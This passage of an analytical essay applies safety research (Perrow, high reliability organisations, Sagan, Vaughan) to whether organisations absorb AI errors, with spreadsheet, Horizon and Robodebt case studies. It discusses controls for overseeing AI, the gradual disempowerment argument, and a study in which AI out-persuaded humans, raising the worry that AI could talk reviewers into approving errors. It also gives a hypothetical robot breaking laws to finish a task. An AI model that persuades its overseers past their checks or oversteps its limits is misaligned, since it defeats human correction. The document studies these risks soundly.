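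*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which corresponds to the first row. Real defences often share weaknesses. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their sealing rings. Having three engines protects passengers against faults that strike one engine at a time, but not against a mistake repeated on all three. SINTEF gives the example of a power cut that disables several safety systems at once. Reason's latent conditions can have the same effect. For example, a staff shortage weakens every check that tired people carry out on that shift.

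### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers based mainly at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to do far better than Perrow's theory would suggest. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports fieldwork on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launched and landed jets on a crowded deck and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months.

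One example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a jet as it lands. For each landing, the crew had to adjust four engines to the aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting was too high, the gear could tear off the aircraft's hook, and if it was too low, the aircraft could roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, so one team's slip would not affect the others. As many as a dozen people listened to the instructions, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought the entire fleet had made perhaps six or seven errors that serious in 20 years.

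This is strong evidence that few errors got through, but weaker evidence that the organisation absorbed errors, because the Navy did not record the setting errors that somebody corrected in time. The crew may have caught thousands of mistakes or may have made very few.

The carriers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors did not punish a sailor who was wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right. SINTEF describes similar flexibility in air traffic control, where staff would join a colleague on a difficult task as "an extra pair of eyes". The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that a shared culture can coordinate people who make their own decisions, so an organisation can be centralised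 and decentralised at the same time.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified five habits of reliable organisations. The first is a preoccupation with failure, which leads people to report small mistakes and treat them as signs of larger problems. The second is a reluctance to accept simple explanations, so people bring in colleagues with different backgrounds who may notice what they missed. Third, they pay close attention to how work is actually done. Fourth, they practise recovering from errors as well as preventing them. Finally, in an emergency they let whoever knows most about the problem decide, whatever that person's rank. Few offices would find this easy, since most of these habits take time that looks wasted when nothing goes wrong.

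Dulac and colleagues think the Berkeley group chose the wrong systems to refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good records support Perrow's theory. The sailors also had authority only to stop operations, which is usually the safer choice. A trader who could approve an order as freely as block it would lack that safeguard. Safety was nearly the main purpose of a peacetime exercise, whereas a company also has to sell its products.

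This criticism of the theory is persuasive, but much of the practical advice still holds, and Dulac and colleagues themselves recommend copying many features of the carriers' safety culture. It is less clear how far that culture can spread. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original researchers studied units such as flight operations, which may not represent the larger organisation. The habits can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, discusses the submarine USS *Greeneville*, which struck a Japanese ship in 2001. Two crew members failed to question their commander although their jobs required it, and the submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours.

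### When more checks make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of the US nuclear arsenal, including its accidents and false warnings of attack. Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory the weaker of the two. One of Sagan's main objections is that redundancy, the use of extra people or equipment as a backup, makes a system more complicated and can make people overconfident.

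*On the Brink*, Sagan's book review in The American Scholar, gives an example from August 2007. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people could have checked the missiles, but each assumed that somebody else had. The pilots thought they were carrying conventional weapons, so in an emergency they would not have followed the procedures for nuclear ones.

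Safety equipment can also cause accidents directly. Dulac and colleagues cite a 1966 accident at a reactor near Detroit, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

After the attacks of September 2001, Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* applied his argument to proposals for more guards at nuclear sites. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists the three ways Sagan thought extra guards could backfire: a single cause may defeat all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and the organisation may take greater risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three. But in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replies that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding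 some could still help substantially.

A calculation gives Bunn some support. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of errors, and a manager adds a second, independent reviewer. If both relax and each misses 20%, only 4% of errors get through. The pair does worse than the original reviewer only if each misses about 32% or more. Carelessness has to be severe before a second check does harm, though much less is enough to cancel most of the benefit. Sagan's case is stronger when the reviewers make the same mistakes, or when managers respond to the extra check by taking on riskier work.

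Sagan's other objection is that organisations learn poorly from accidents when somebody might take the blame. In 1980 a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a metal socket, which pierced a missile and released its fuel. Two airmen, David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy, entered the control area to find a way to stop the leak. A spark from a fan ignited the vapour, and Livingston died of his injuries. The Air Force said Livingston had turned on the fan without an order, which Kennedy disputed, and blamed him rather than the designers or the senior officers in charge. But Sagan acknowledges that this accident and others led to important improvements, including solid-fuel missiles.

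Reason explains why blame does harm even when it falls on the right person. An organisation needs reports of small mistakes to find its weak points, and people who expect punishment will keep quiet. He cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, so punishing every lapse would mostly discourage honest reports.

### How a known fault came to look safe

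The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Two rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in a joint of a booster rocket and let hot gas escape. NASA already knew that the seals could be damaged. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

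The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When engineers first found some after a flight, they investigated and decided that the remaining material left enough of a safety margin. From then on, they treated similar damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what earlier flights had survived and raised the limit again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes it as people gradually coming to regard an unsafe practice as normal because no disaster follows.

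The safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 all returned safely. The O-ring damage was more informative than the crews' survival because it was direct evidence that a defence was failing.

The engineers who wanted to wait also had trouble making their case from past flights, because they looked mainly at the flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission on the accident included the flights without damage and found a much clearer pattern. The O-rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. Perrow says accident investigators make a similar mistake by not looking at the plants where nothing happened.

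According to Dulac and colleagues, the decision to launch also rested partly on the belief that the second O-ring, the backup seal, would hold if the first failed. But the first O-ring's failure led the second to fail too.

Perrow counts *Challenger* among the accidents that came from large, avoidable mistakes. If Vaughan is right, those mistakes were hard to recognise at the time, and telling people to follow the rules would have achieved little because they mostly had. NASA's later history supports her view. In 2003, foam struck the shuttle *Columbia* during its launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes how senior managers had dismissed the foam strike because debris had hit earlier shuttles.

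Still, a normalised fault is much easier to identify after an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. If NASA had treated each one as a reason not to launch, the shuttle would never have flown. Most organisations also have to tolerate some known faults, and Vaughan's account gives them little help in choosing which.

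### What the theories imply for a new source of error

These theories predate today's AI systems, but they have different implications for any new source of error. On Perrow's view, the error rate matters less than where the errors enter. A loosely coupled office should absorb them much as it absorbs spreadsheet mistakes, while a complex and tightly coupled plant will eventually have an accident even if the new tool is rarely wrong. A tool could also make an office more tightly coupled, if the office uses it to remove the delay between a report and the resulting action.

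Reason's model is about the checks an organisation already has. A new kind of error is most dangerous if several of them miss it for the same reason, or if managers cut back on checking because the tool usually works. The Berkeley research suggests that two organisations with the same tool could have very different results, depending on whether their staff report mistakes and can stop the work.

Sagan would expect an extra reviewer to help less than managers hope, and he would expect the person who approved a faulty output to take the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety already push responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the tools. Vaughan's account suggests that a long series of harmless errors will make people less careful. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that this is already happening in AI development.

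Several of these predictions can be true at once. Perrow and the Berkeley group clearly disagree only about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that dispute remains unsettled, partly because it is hard to test. SINTEF reports complaints that Perrow's two properties are too vague to measure, and an analysis by Andrew Hopkins that attributes most of the recent major accidents to other causes. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry that measured both properties and supported him. High reliability organisations can also be hard to define. Roberts defined one as an organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify.

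They also criticise both sides for relying too heavily on redundancy. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a process or allow more time between steps, and they don't have to foresee every accident to limit the damage. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. Perrow also recommends simpler and looser systems, so the practical disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns what to do when a dangerous activity can't be slowed down.

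### Dietterich on where to use AI

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) draws on the high reliability research in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* to argue that people should not deploy AI in high-risk situations where the surrounding organisation can't become highly reliable. Whether a tool is acceptable depends on how well the software and the people perform together, so the same tool may be acceptable in one organisation but not in another.

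His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales had used at 15 public events to look for people with outstanding arrest warrants. The software correctly identified 234 people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alerts were wrong. That figure is a share of alerts, not of passers-by, most of whom would have triggered no alert. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the software is quite accurate, because so few people in a crowd are wanted. Suppose that 20 people in a crowd of 100,000 are wanted and the software finds them all. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms, and about 83% of its alerts will be wrong.

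Dietterich still thinks that such a system could be safe at a public event. The South Wales figures average 179 alerts per event. At two minutes each, checking them would take about six hours of work, which a small team could share. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a fuller version of his argument, also suggests looking for patterns in the false alarms, keeping the list of warrants up to date, and using other methods where the software is known to be weak, for example on people with dark skin.

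Dietterich contrasts this with a proposal to put face recognition in American police officers' body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed can't stop to compare photographs, which makes the situation tightly coupled in Perrow's terms. Dietterich finds it hard to imagine any organisation that could make a false alarm safe during a gunfight.

The argument would be stronger with a comparison to officers working without the software, who also mistake one person for another. Better software would also help. Reducing false matches to one in 10,000 would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 20 correct alerts in the crowd of 100,000. But a third of the alerts would still be wrong, and an officer with a second or two to react could not tell which. The police could send the alerts to a control room first, where somebody would have time to compare the faces, but the officer would have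 to wait for the answer.

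## The opposing views on whether AI errors will be absorbed

Dietterich judges each use of AI by the organisation around it. Other researchers make broader predictions. Some expect most organisations to keep AI errors under control for ordinary commercial reasons, while others expect AI to weaken the people and procedures that now catch mistakes. Much of this disagreement is about how organisations behave under competition, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on how good AI will become.

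### The case that organisations will cope

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They expect AI to become far more advanced but think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough.

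They expect that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", because mistakes cost money for deployers, the companies or agencies that put AI systems to work. Deployers also tend to try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. Suppose an owner tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and the owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it more responsibility.

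Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that engineers already use elsewhere to having a person approve every action, which would remove most of the benefit of automation. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Fail-safes return a faulty system to a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives a system access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. For example, an AI agent that pays invoices might be allowed to pay only existing suppliers, up to $5,000 each, after a day's delay in which an employee can cancel the payment. It could then make mistakes fairly often without costing the firm much. The hard blocks that stopped part of Citigroup's mistaken share order were a control of this type.

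Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to fail where companies can pass the costs of accidents on to other people, and they want regulators to step in there. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made neglect expensive. Self-driving cars are a more encouraging example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but these are only a few companies, and a car crash is an unusually visible error. Companies can respond only to losses that they can trace to a cause. The insurance company with the inconsistent underwriters was under commercial pressure too, but its executives had not noticed the problem.

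The essay allows for several exceptions. It excludes military AI because that involves classified capabilities and different pressures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large deployer could do enormous damage before its losses put it out of business, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They expect reviewers who have to approve everything to start approving things without checking them. They also say that on social media, market forces were probably not enough and regulators were slow, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. These exceptions are broad, and the one for large deployers could extend to ordinary offices if most of them rely on the same few AI suppliers.

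Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended the essay and added to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI does not even seem particularly hard, whether or not anyone solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Their technical research is more cautious. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that recommends measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Reliability affects how much of an agent's work people have to check. If a tool fails only on handwritten invoices, an employee can check just those, but if an equally accurate tool fails unpredictably, the employee has to check every invoice.

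The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its risks are abnormal, because new and dangerous abilities can surprise even the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the best protection is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They concede that slow adoption does not hold back attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The exchange is about deliberate misuse, but it is also relevant to honest mistakes, because some of the resilience in the optimistic case is what Narayanan and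 Kapoor recommend and have not yet observed.

### Two predictions and what has happened since

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that organisations would be slow to adopt AI for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, and cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. The example also counts against their prediction, because hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness came to light.

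The evidence since then is mixed. The Gallup, McKinsey and PYMNTS surveys found that AI is widely used at work, but that few large US companies would let agents act independently. AI's use has spread faster than its authority to act, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But none of these surveys separates consequential tasks from trivial ones. The guide cites a more specific figure, that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, but this is too old to be much of a guide to current practice.

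Even some critics accept the general timescale. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes other predictions in the essay but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still put the timescale at decades. Under two years is too short to confirm such a prediction, but a rush to let AI make consequential decisions in that time could have been evidence against it.

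Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interest. A system that could talk its reviewers into anything would be hard to supervise. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had never pushed humans to the limit of such abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, so it can improve along with AI.

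Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who could research the topics and earn cash bonuses, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. No individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the average for AI.

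The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and that people were already close to the limit in persuasion. The result counts against their view. They had also said it was unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, so they could argue that their claim did not cover the limitation the study found. That argument would not help an organisation, which has to deal with AI at its normal speed.

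In a further experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked to an AI system, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The experiment makes the narrower claim less plausible, because Narayanan and Kapoor had based it partly on the idea that skilled people leave AI little room for improvement. But it does not refute the claim. They had already dismissed a similar test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily and the test showed little about persuading them to do something dangerous. A donation of at most £1 is even weaker evidence. The fundraisers also worked alone, while the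 prediction was mainly about teams.

The narrower claim may not be the most important one for the absorption of errors, because an employee who approves a faulty recommendation usually isn't acting against their own interest in any way they would notice. They have believed something false, which does them no harm at the time. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

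Most of the persuasion wore off. Among people recontacted after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Organisations may therefore benefit from waiting before they act on advice, though this won't help if they have already signed a contract.

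### The case that AI weakens correction

The pessimistic argument is that AI adds errors while removing the means of finding them. Two papers supply most of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are concerned with how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, deal more directly with mistakes inside organisations. Put together and applied to errors, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

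1. Institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to do their work, and those people can object or refuse.
2. Competition pushes organisations to give this work to AI and to cut back on oversight.
3. The people who remain become worse at finding AI's mistakes.
4. Other institutions do not make up for the loss, because they are under the same pressure.
5. More mistakes therefore go uncorrected, and people may eventually be unable to regain control.

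The most original part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that institutions depend on people. They think officials' discretion and soldiers' ability to refuse an order matter more than the deliberate influence of voters and consumers. They compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Most organisations in the spreadsheet interviews relied on people's plausibility checks and had few formal controls to replace them. But people also cause many of the errors that other people catch, so an organisation with fewer people has fewer of those errors as well as fewer checks.

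The premise about competition contradicts the optimistic case. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business, perhaps until they can't compete at all. They also expect firms to stop training people for tasks they think AI will take over, even before it does. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they also think that reviewing every decision either becomes a formality or loses to a less safe alternative. The two sides disagree about whether cheaper controls, such as audits and limited permissions, will survive.

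A rough calculation shows why both views could be right. Suppose that 1% of an AI tool's outputs are wrong, each uncaught error costs $500, and checking every output costs $2 apiece and catches 70% of the errors. The check saves $3.50 per output (1% × 70% × $500), so a firm that pays for its own errors has good reason to keep it. If customers bear $400 of each loss, the check saves the firm only 70 cents, and the firm will probably drop it unless a regulator or court intervenes. Even a firm that bears the full loss may drop the check if a better tool halves the error rate, since the saving falls to $1.75. Dropping it would be sensible if every error cost about $500, but dangerous if that average included a rare error that could ruin the firm or someone else.

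Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the remaining checks will also get worse. People's trust in a tool that is usually right grows faster than is justified, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean the gap between how much people rely on a tool and how much they should. An AI system may cite documents that do not support its conclusion, or turn weak evidence into a polished report that leaves out the doubts. The organisation may keep what they call fictional human oversight, in which a reviewer signs off each case but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. If the reviewer approves 98% of outputs unchanged, the tool may be very good or the reviewer may have stopped reading. They recommend finding out by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer detects.

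Kasneci and Kasneci explain how checking could decay but do not estimate how often it does. They describe their paper as a perspective and note that some of the studies they cite took place in simulated or controlled settings.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people cannot rely on other institutions to compensate. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Even a helpful intervention may move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. These examples show that institutions can fail to restrain each other, but not that they usually will. Institutions did respond to the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, with new curbs on trading that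 included circuit breakers.

The conclusion also depends on AI continuing to improve and spread for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. That assumption may not hold here, because businesses and governments that have become bad at correcting mistakes might also become bad at developing AI, or their failures might become so obvious that people stop using AI. But an organisation could do a lot of damage before then, and the argument about errors is worrying even without complete disempowerment.

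### The view that it depends on the use

Both arguments are compatible with a more modest position, that organisations will absorb AI errors in some uses and not in others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses to resemble transport, where people can usually trace an accident to a product, and others to resemble social media, where they can't. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend controls that become stricter as the risk increases. An AI system at a bank might sort incoming mail by itself, but need an employee's confirmation to change a customer's address and a separate check of the evidence before closing an account. Dietterich similarly distinguishes face recognition at a public event from face recognition in a police officer's body camera.

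In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against combining their view with that of *AI 2027*, which raises concerns about imminent superintelligence. They argue that the two views rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society that a mixture may contradict itself. That may be true of forecasts for the whole of society, but it is less of a problem for someone deciding which tasks to give an AI tool. That person can treat a draft letter and a drug dose differently without a theory of superintelligence.

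A more practical difficulty is that the way people use AI tools changes. A manager who reads a summary alongside the full report may end up reading only the summary, without anyone having decided on this. An error that costs $10 in a low-risk task is unimportant on its own, but costs $10 million if the system makes it a million times. An organisation that sorts its AI tools by risk only once, when it buys them, could soon be applying the wrong controls.

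### Four points of disagreement

The arguments on each side suggest that whether an organisation will absorb AI errors depends on four features of how it uses AI.

| Question | Why organisations might absorb AI errors | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs advisory or binding? | People weigh them with other information, and limited permissions restrict what a wrong output can do. | Competition pushes firms to let AI act alone, and busy staff treat its advice as settled. |
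| Do people notice the errors? | Large errors look strange, and audits and monitoring catch others. | AI errors often look plausible, and people stop checking a tool that is usually right. |
| Are the errors independent or shared? | Organisations use different tools, data and checks, so errors happen one at a time. | Many organisations rely on the same few models, which can make the same mistake everywhere at once. |
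| Does checking keep pace? | Organisations adopt AI slowly and can also use it to find errors. | AI produces work faster than qualified people can judge it. |

An organisation doesn't need a favourable answer to all four questions. It can safely miss many errors if nobody relies on the output alone, and it can allow binding outputs if someone notices mistakes in time to reverse them. Shared errors are harder to deal with because they can get past several protections at once. If a manager checks a doubtful figure with a colleague who has asked the same AI model, the colleague may repeat the mistake.

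## Whether the output advises a person or settles the matter

Caulkins and colleagues asked managers why spreadsheet errors did so little damage. The managers said it was partly because people weighed the figures alongside other things they knew. If that is right, errors should do far more damage where an output takes effect directly or staff treat it as settled. Public failures allow a rough test, because courts, auditors or journalists have often worked out who relied on the output and how.

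### Spreadsheet errors that became public

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a list of spreadsheet disasters reported in the press. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, removed duplicates and doubtful cases and classified the remaining 121 incidents, which date from 1995 to 2026. Seventy-one came from ordinary mistakes in writing formulas, entering data or moving it. About a quarter of the incidents could have happened even if every figure had been correct. For example, several public bodies released spreadsheets with personal data in hidden rows or sheets.

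Most working spreadsheets contain ordinary mistakes, so such mistakes can't explain why these particular spreadsheets ended badly. Thorne and Collins conclude that disasters differ from other cases in how important the spreadsheet is, and rarely in the size of the error. A spreadsheet's importance depends on the decisions that rest on it and on whether anyone checks the result before acting.

Officials in Gallatin County, Montana, used a spreadsheet to set tax rates, and a faulty formula in it led taxpayers to overpay by $8.5 million. The county then had to cut its fire department's budget to make up the shortfall. A tax bill is about as binding as an output can be, because the recipient can't weigh it against other information and decide to pay less.

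JPMorgan's case is less clear-cut. In 2012 the American bank lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, after a spreadsheet had understated the risk. The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had approved the risk model under pressure and kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand. A risk figure is formally only advice to managers, but it also helps to determine how large a position traders may hold, so a figure that is too low can in effect authorise a larger position. The bank made other mistakes, and it might have lost a great deal of money even with a correct spreadsheet.

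Two further cases suggest that organisations have other protections besides a person who weighs the output. In 2003 the Canadian energy company TransAlta misaligned its bids for power contracts through a cut-and-paste mistake, could not withdraw them, and lost $24 million. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education money when it was due $25 million, because a row had shifted in the file that distributed the funds. Nobody weighed that figure before the state paid it either, but the county noticed the error and returned the extra $80 million. The larger error did less damage because the payment could be reversed and the county was honest.

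Thorne and Collins acknowledge that the archive contains only failures that became public. This is a particular problem for their main conclusion. Errors in unimportant spreadsheets rarely make the news, so nearly all the spreadsheets in the archive would be important even if organisations handled errors equally well in both kinds. A proper test would also need to include important spreadsheets whose errors somebody caught in time. Thorne and Collins also write that organisations give spreadsheets more authority than they used to. That may be true, but they did not measure authority, and part of the archive's recent growth comes from a systematic search for new cases.

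Three public bodies provide a stricter test because investigators closely examined both the error and how staff treated the output. All three used fairly simple software that followed fixed rules, not modern AI.

### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon displayed a shortfall. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that faults in the software could produce false shortfalls. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found 25 such faults, 22 of which had a lasting effect on branch accounts.

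The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how these figures became binding. Postmasters, who ran the branches, could not dispute a figure within Horizon. A branch could not start a new trading period until the postmaster had declared its accounts, and the postmaster had to cover any shortfall with their own money or out of future pay. If a postmaster challenged a shortfall through the telephone helpline, the Post Office still treated the amount as an undisputed debt. It assumed that the postmaster had been dishonest or careless unless they proved otherwise.

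The Post Office could have checked, because Fujitsu kept a record of every keystroke in every branch. But getting that record took time and money, so the Post Office relied on management reports that Fraser found confusing and sometimes wrong. Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts remotely, and the change would look as if the postmaster had made it. In one 2001 case, Royal Mail engineers visited a branch and saw sales appear that nobody had made, but Fujitsu still blamed the operator.

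By 2010 staff at both organisations knew of a fault that was affecting about 40 branches. A note for a meeting about it warned that the news could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". That year an internal report defended Horizon partly by citing the Post Office's record of successful prosecutions. This was circular, because those prosecutions depended on Horizon's figures.

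Investigators, lawyers and judges all had the chance to weigh the evidence before a postmaster went to prison. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The courts therefore stopped only about 5% of the cases that reached them, though this is a rough measure of how well they caught Horizon's errors, since some of the 1,000 may really have taken money. Many of the courts never tested Horizon's figures. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, thinks it very likely that prosecutors charged many postmasters with both theft and false accounting. A defence lawyer would usually have advised that pleading guilty to false accounting made immediate imprisonment much less likely. The Court of Appeal later defined a "Horizon case" as a prosecution that depended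 on Horizon's reliability and had no independent evidence that any money was missing (judgment on the legal database BAILII). In such a case, another lawyer or judge gave the postmaster no extra protection unless they asked for other evidence.

The Post Office also suspended thousands of postmasters, and many more people paid for losses that did not exist. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of these deaths but regards a connection as a real possibility.

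Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. *Computer Weekly* reported the problems in 2009, and independent investigators whom the Post Office appointed in 2012 found that the system could be flawed. The Post Office kept defending Horizon until the High Court case ended in 2019. In 2021 the Court of Appeal allowed 39 of the 42 appeals before it (4 Pump Court, *Hamilton & Ors v Post Office Ltd*, 2021). Most of the other convictions stood until 2024, when a television drama caused a public outcry that led to a law exonerating the postmasters (RNZ, 2025). The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions were quashed under that law.

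By the end of September 2026, the redress schemes for postmasters had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, an average of roughly £124,000 each, and had settled 87% of the claims received. These are the most recent figures, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (October 2026). Running the schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*.

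### Robodebt

Horizon's figures were wrong because of unintended faults, whereas the software in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers wanted but used a wrong method. From July 2015 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. As SBS News' *'We're not bad people'* explains, the scheme compared income records from the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax office had annual totals, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts.

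Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 credits them with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so their honest claim looks false. Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income, but the government applied it to people who had claimed benefits for part of a year, for whom it was least reliable because their income had usually changed.

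Before Robodebt, officials used a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient of the letter had to explain the mismatch, often with payslips from years before. If they couldn't, the average became the basis for a debt. An advisory output had become binding, although the underlying data had hardly changed.

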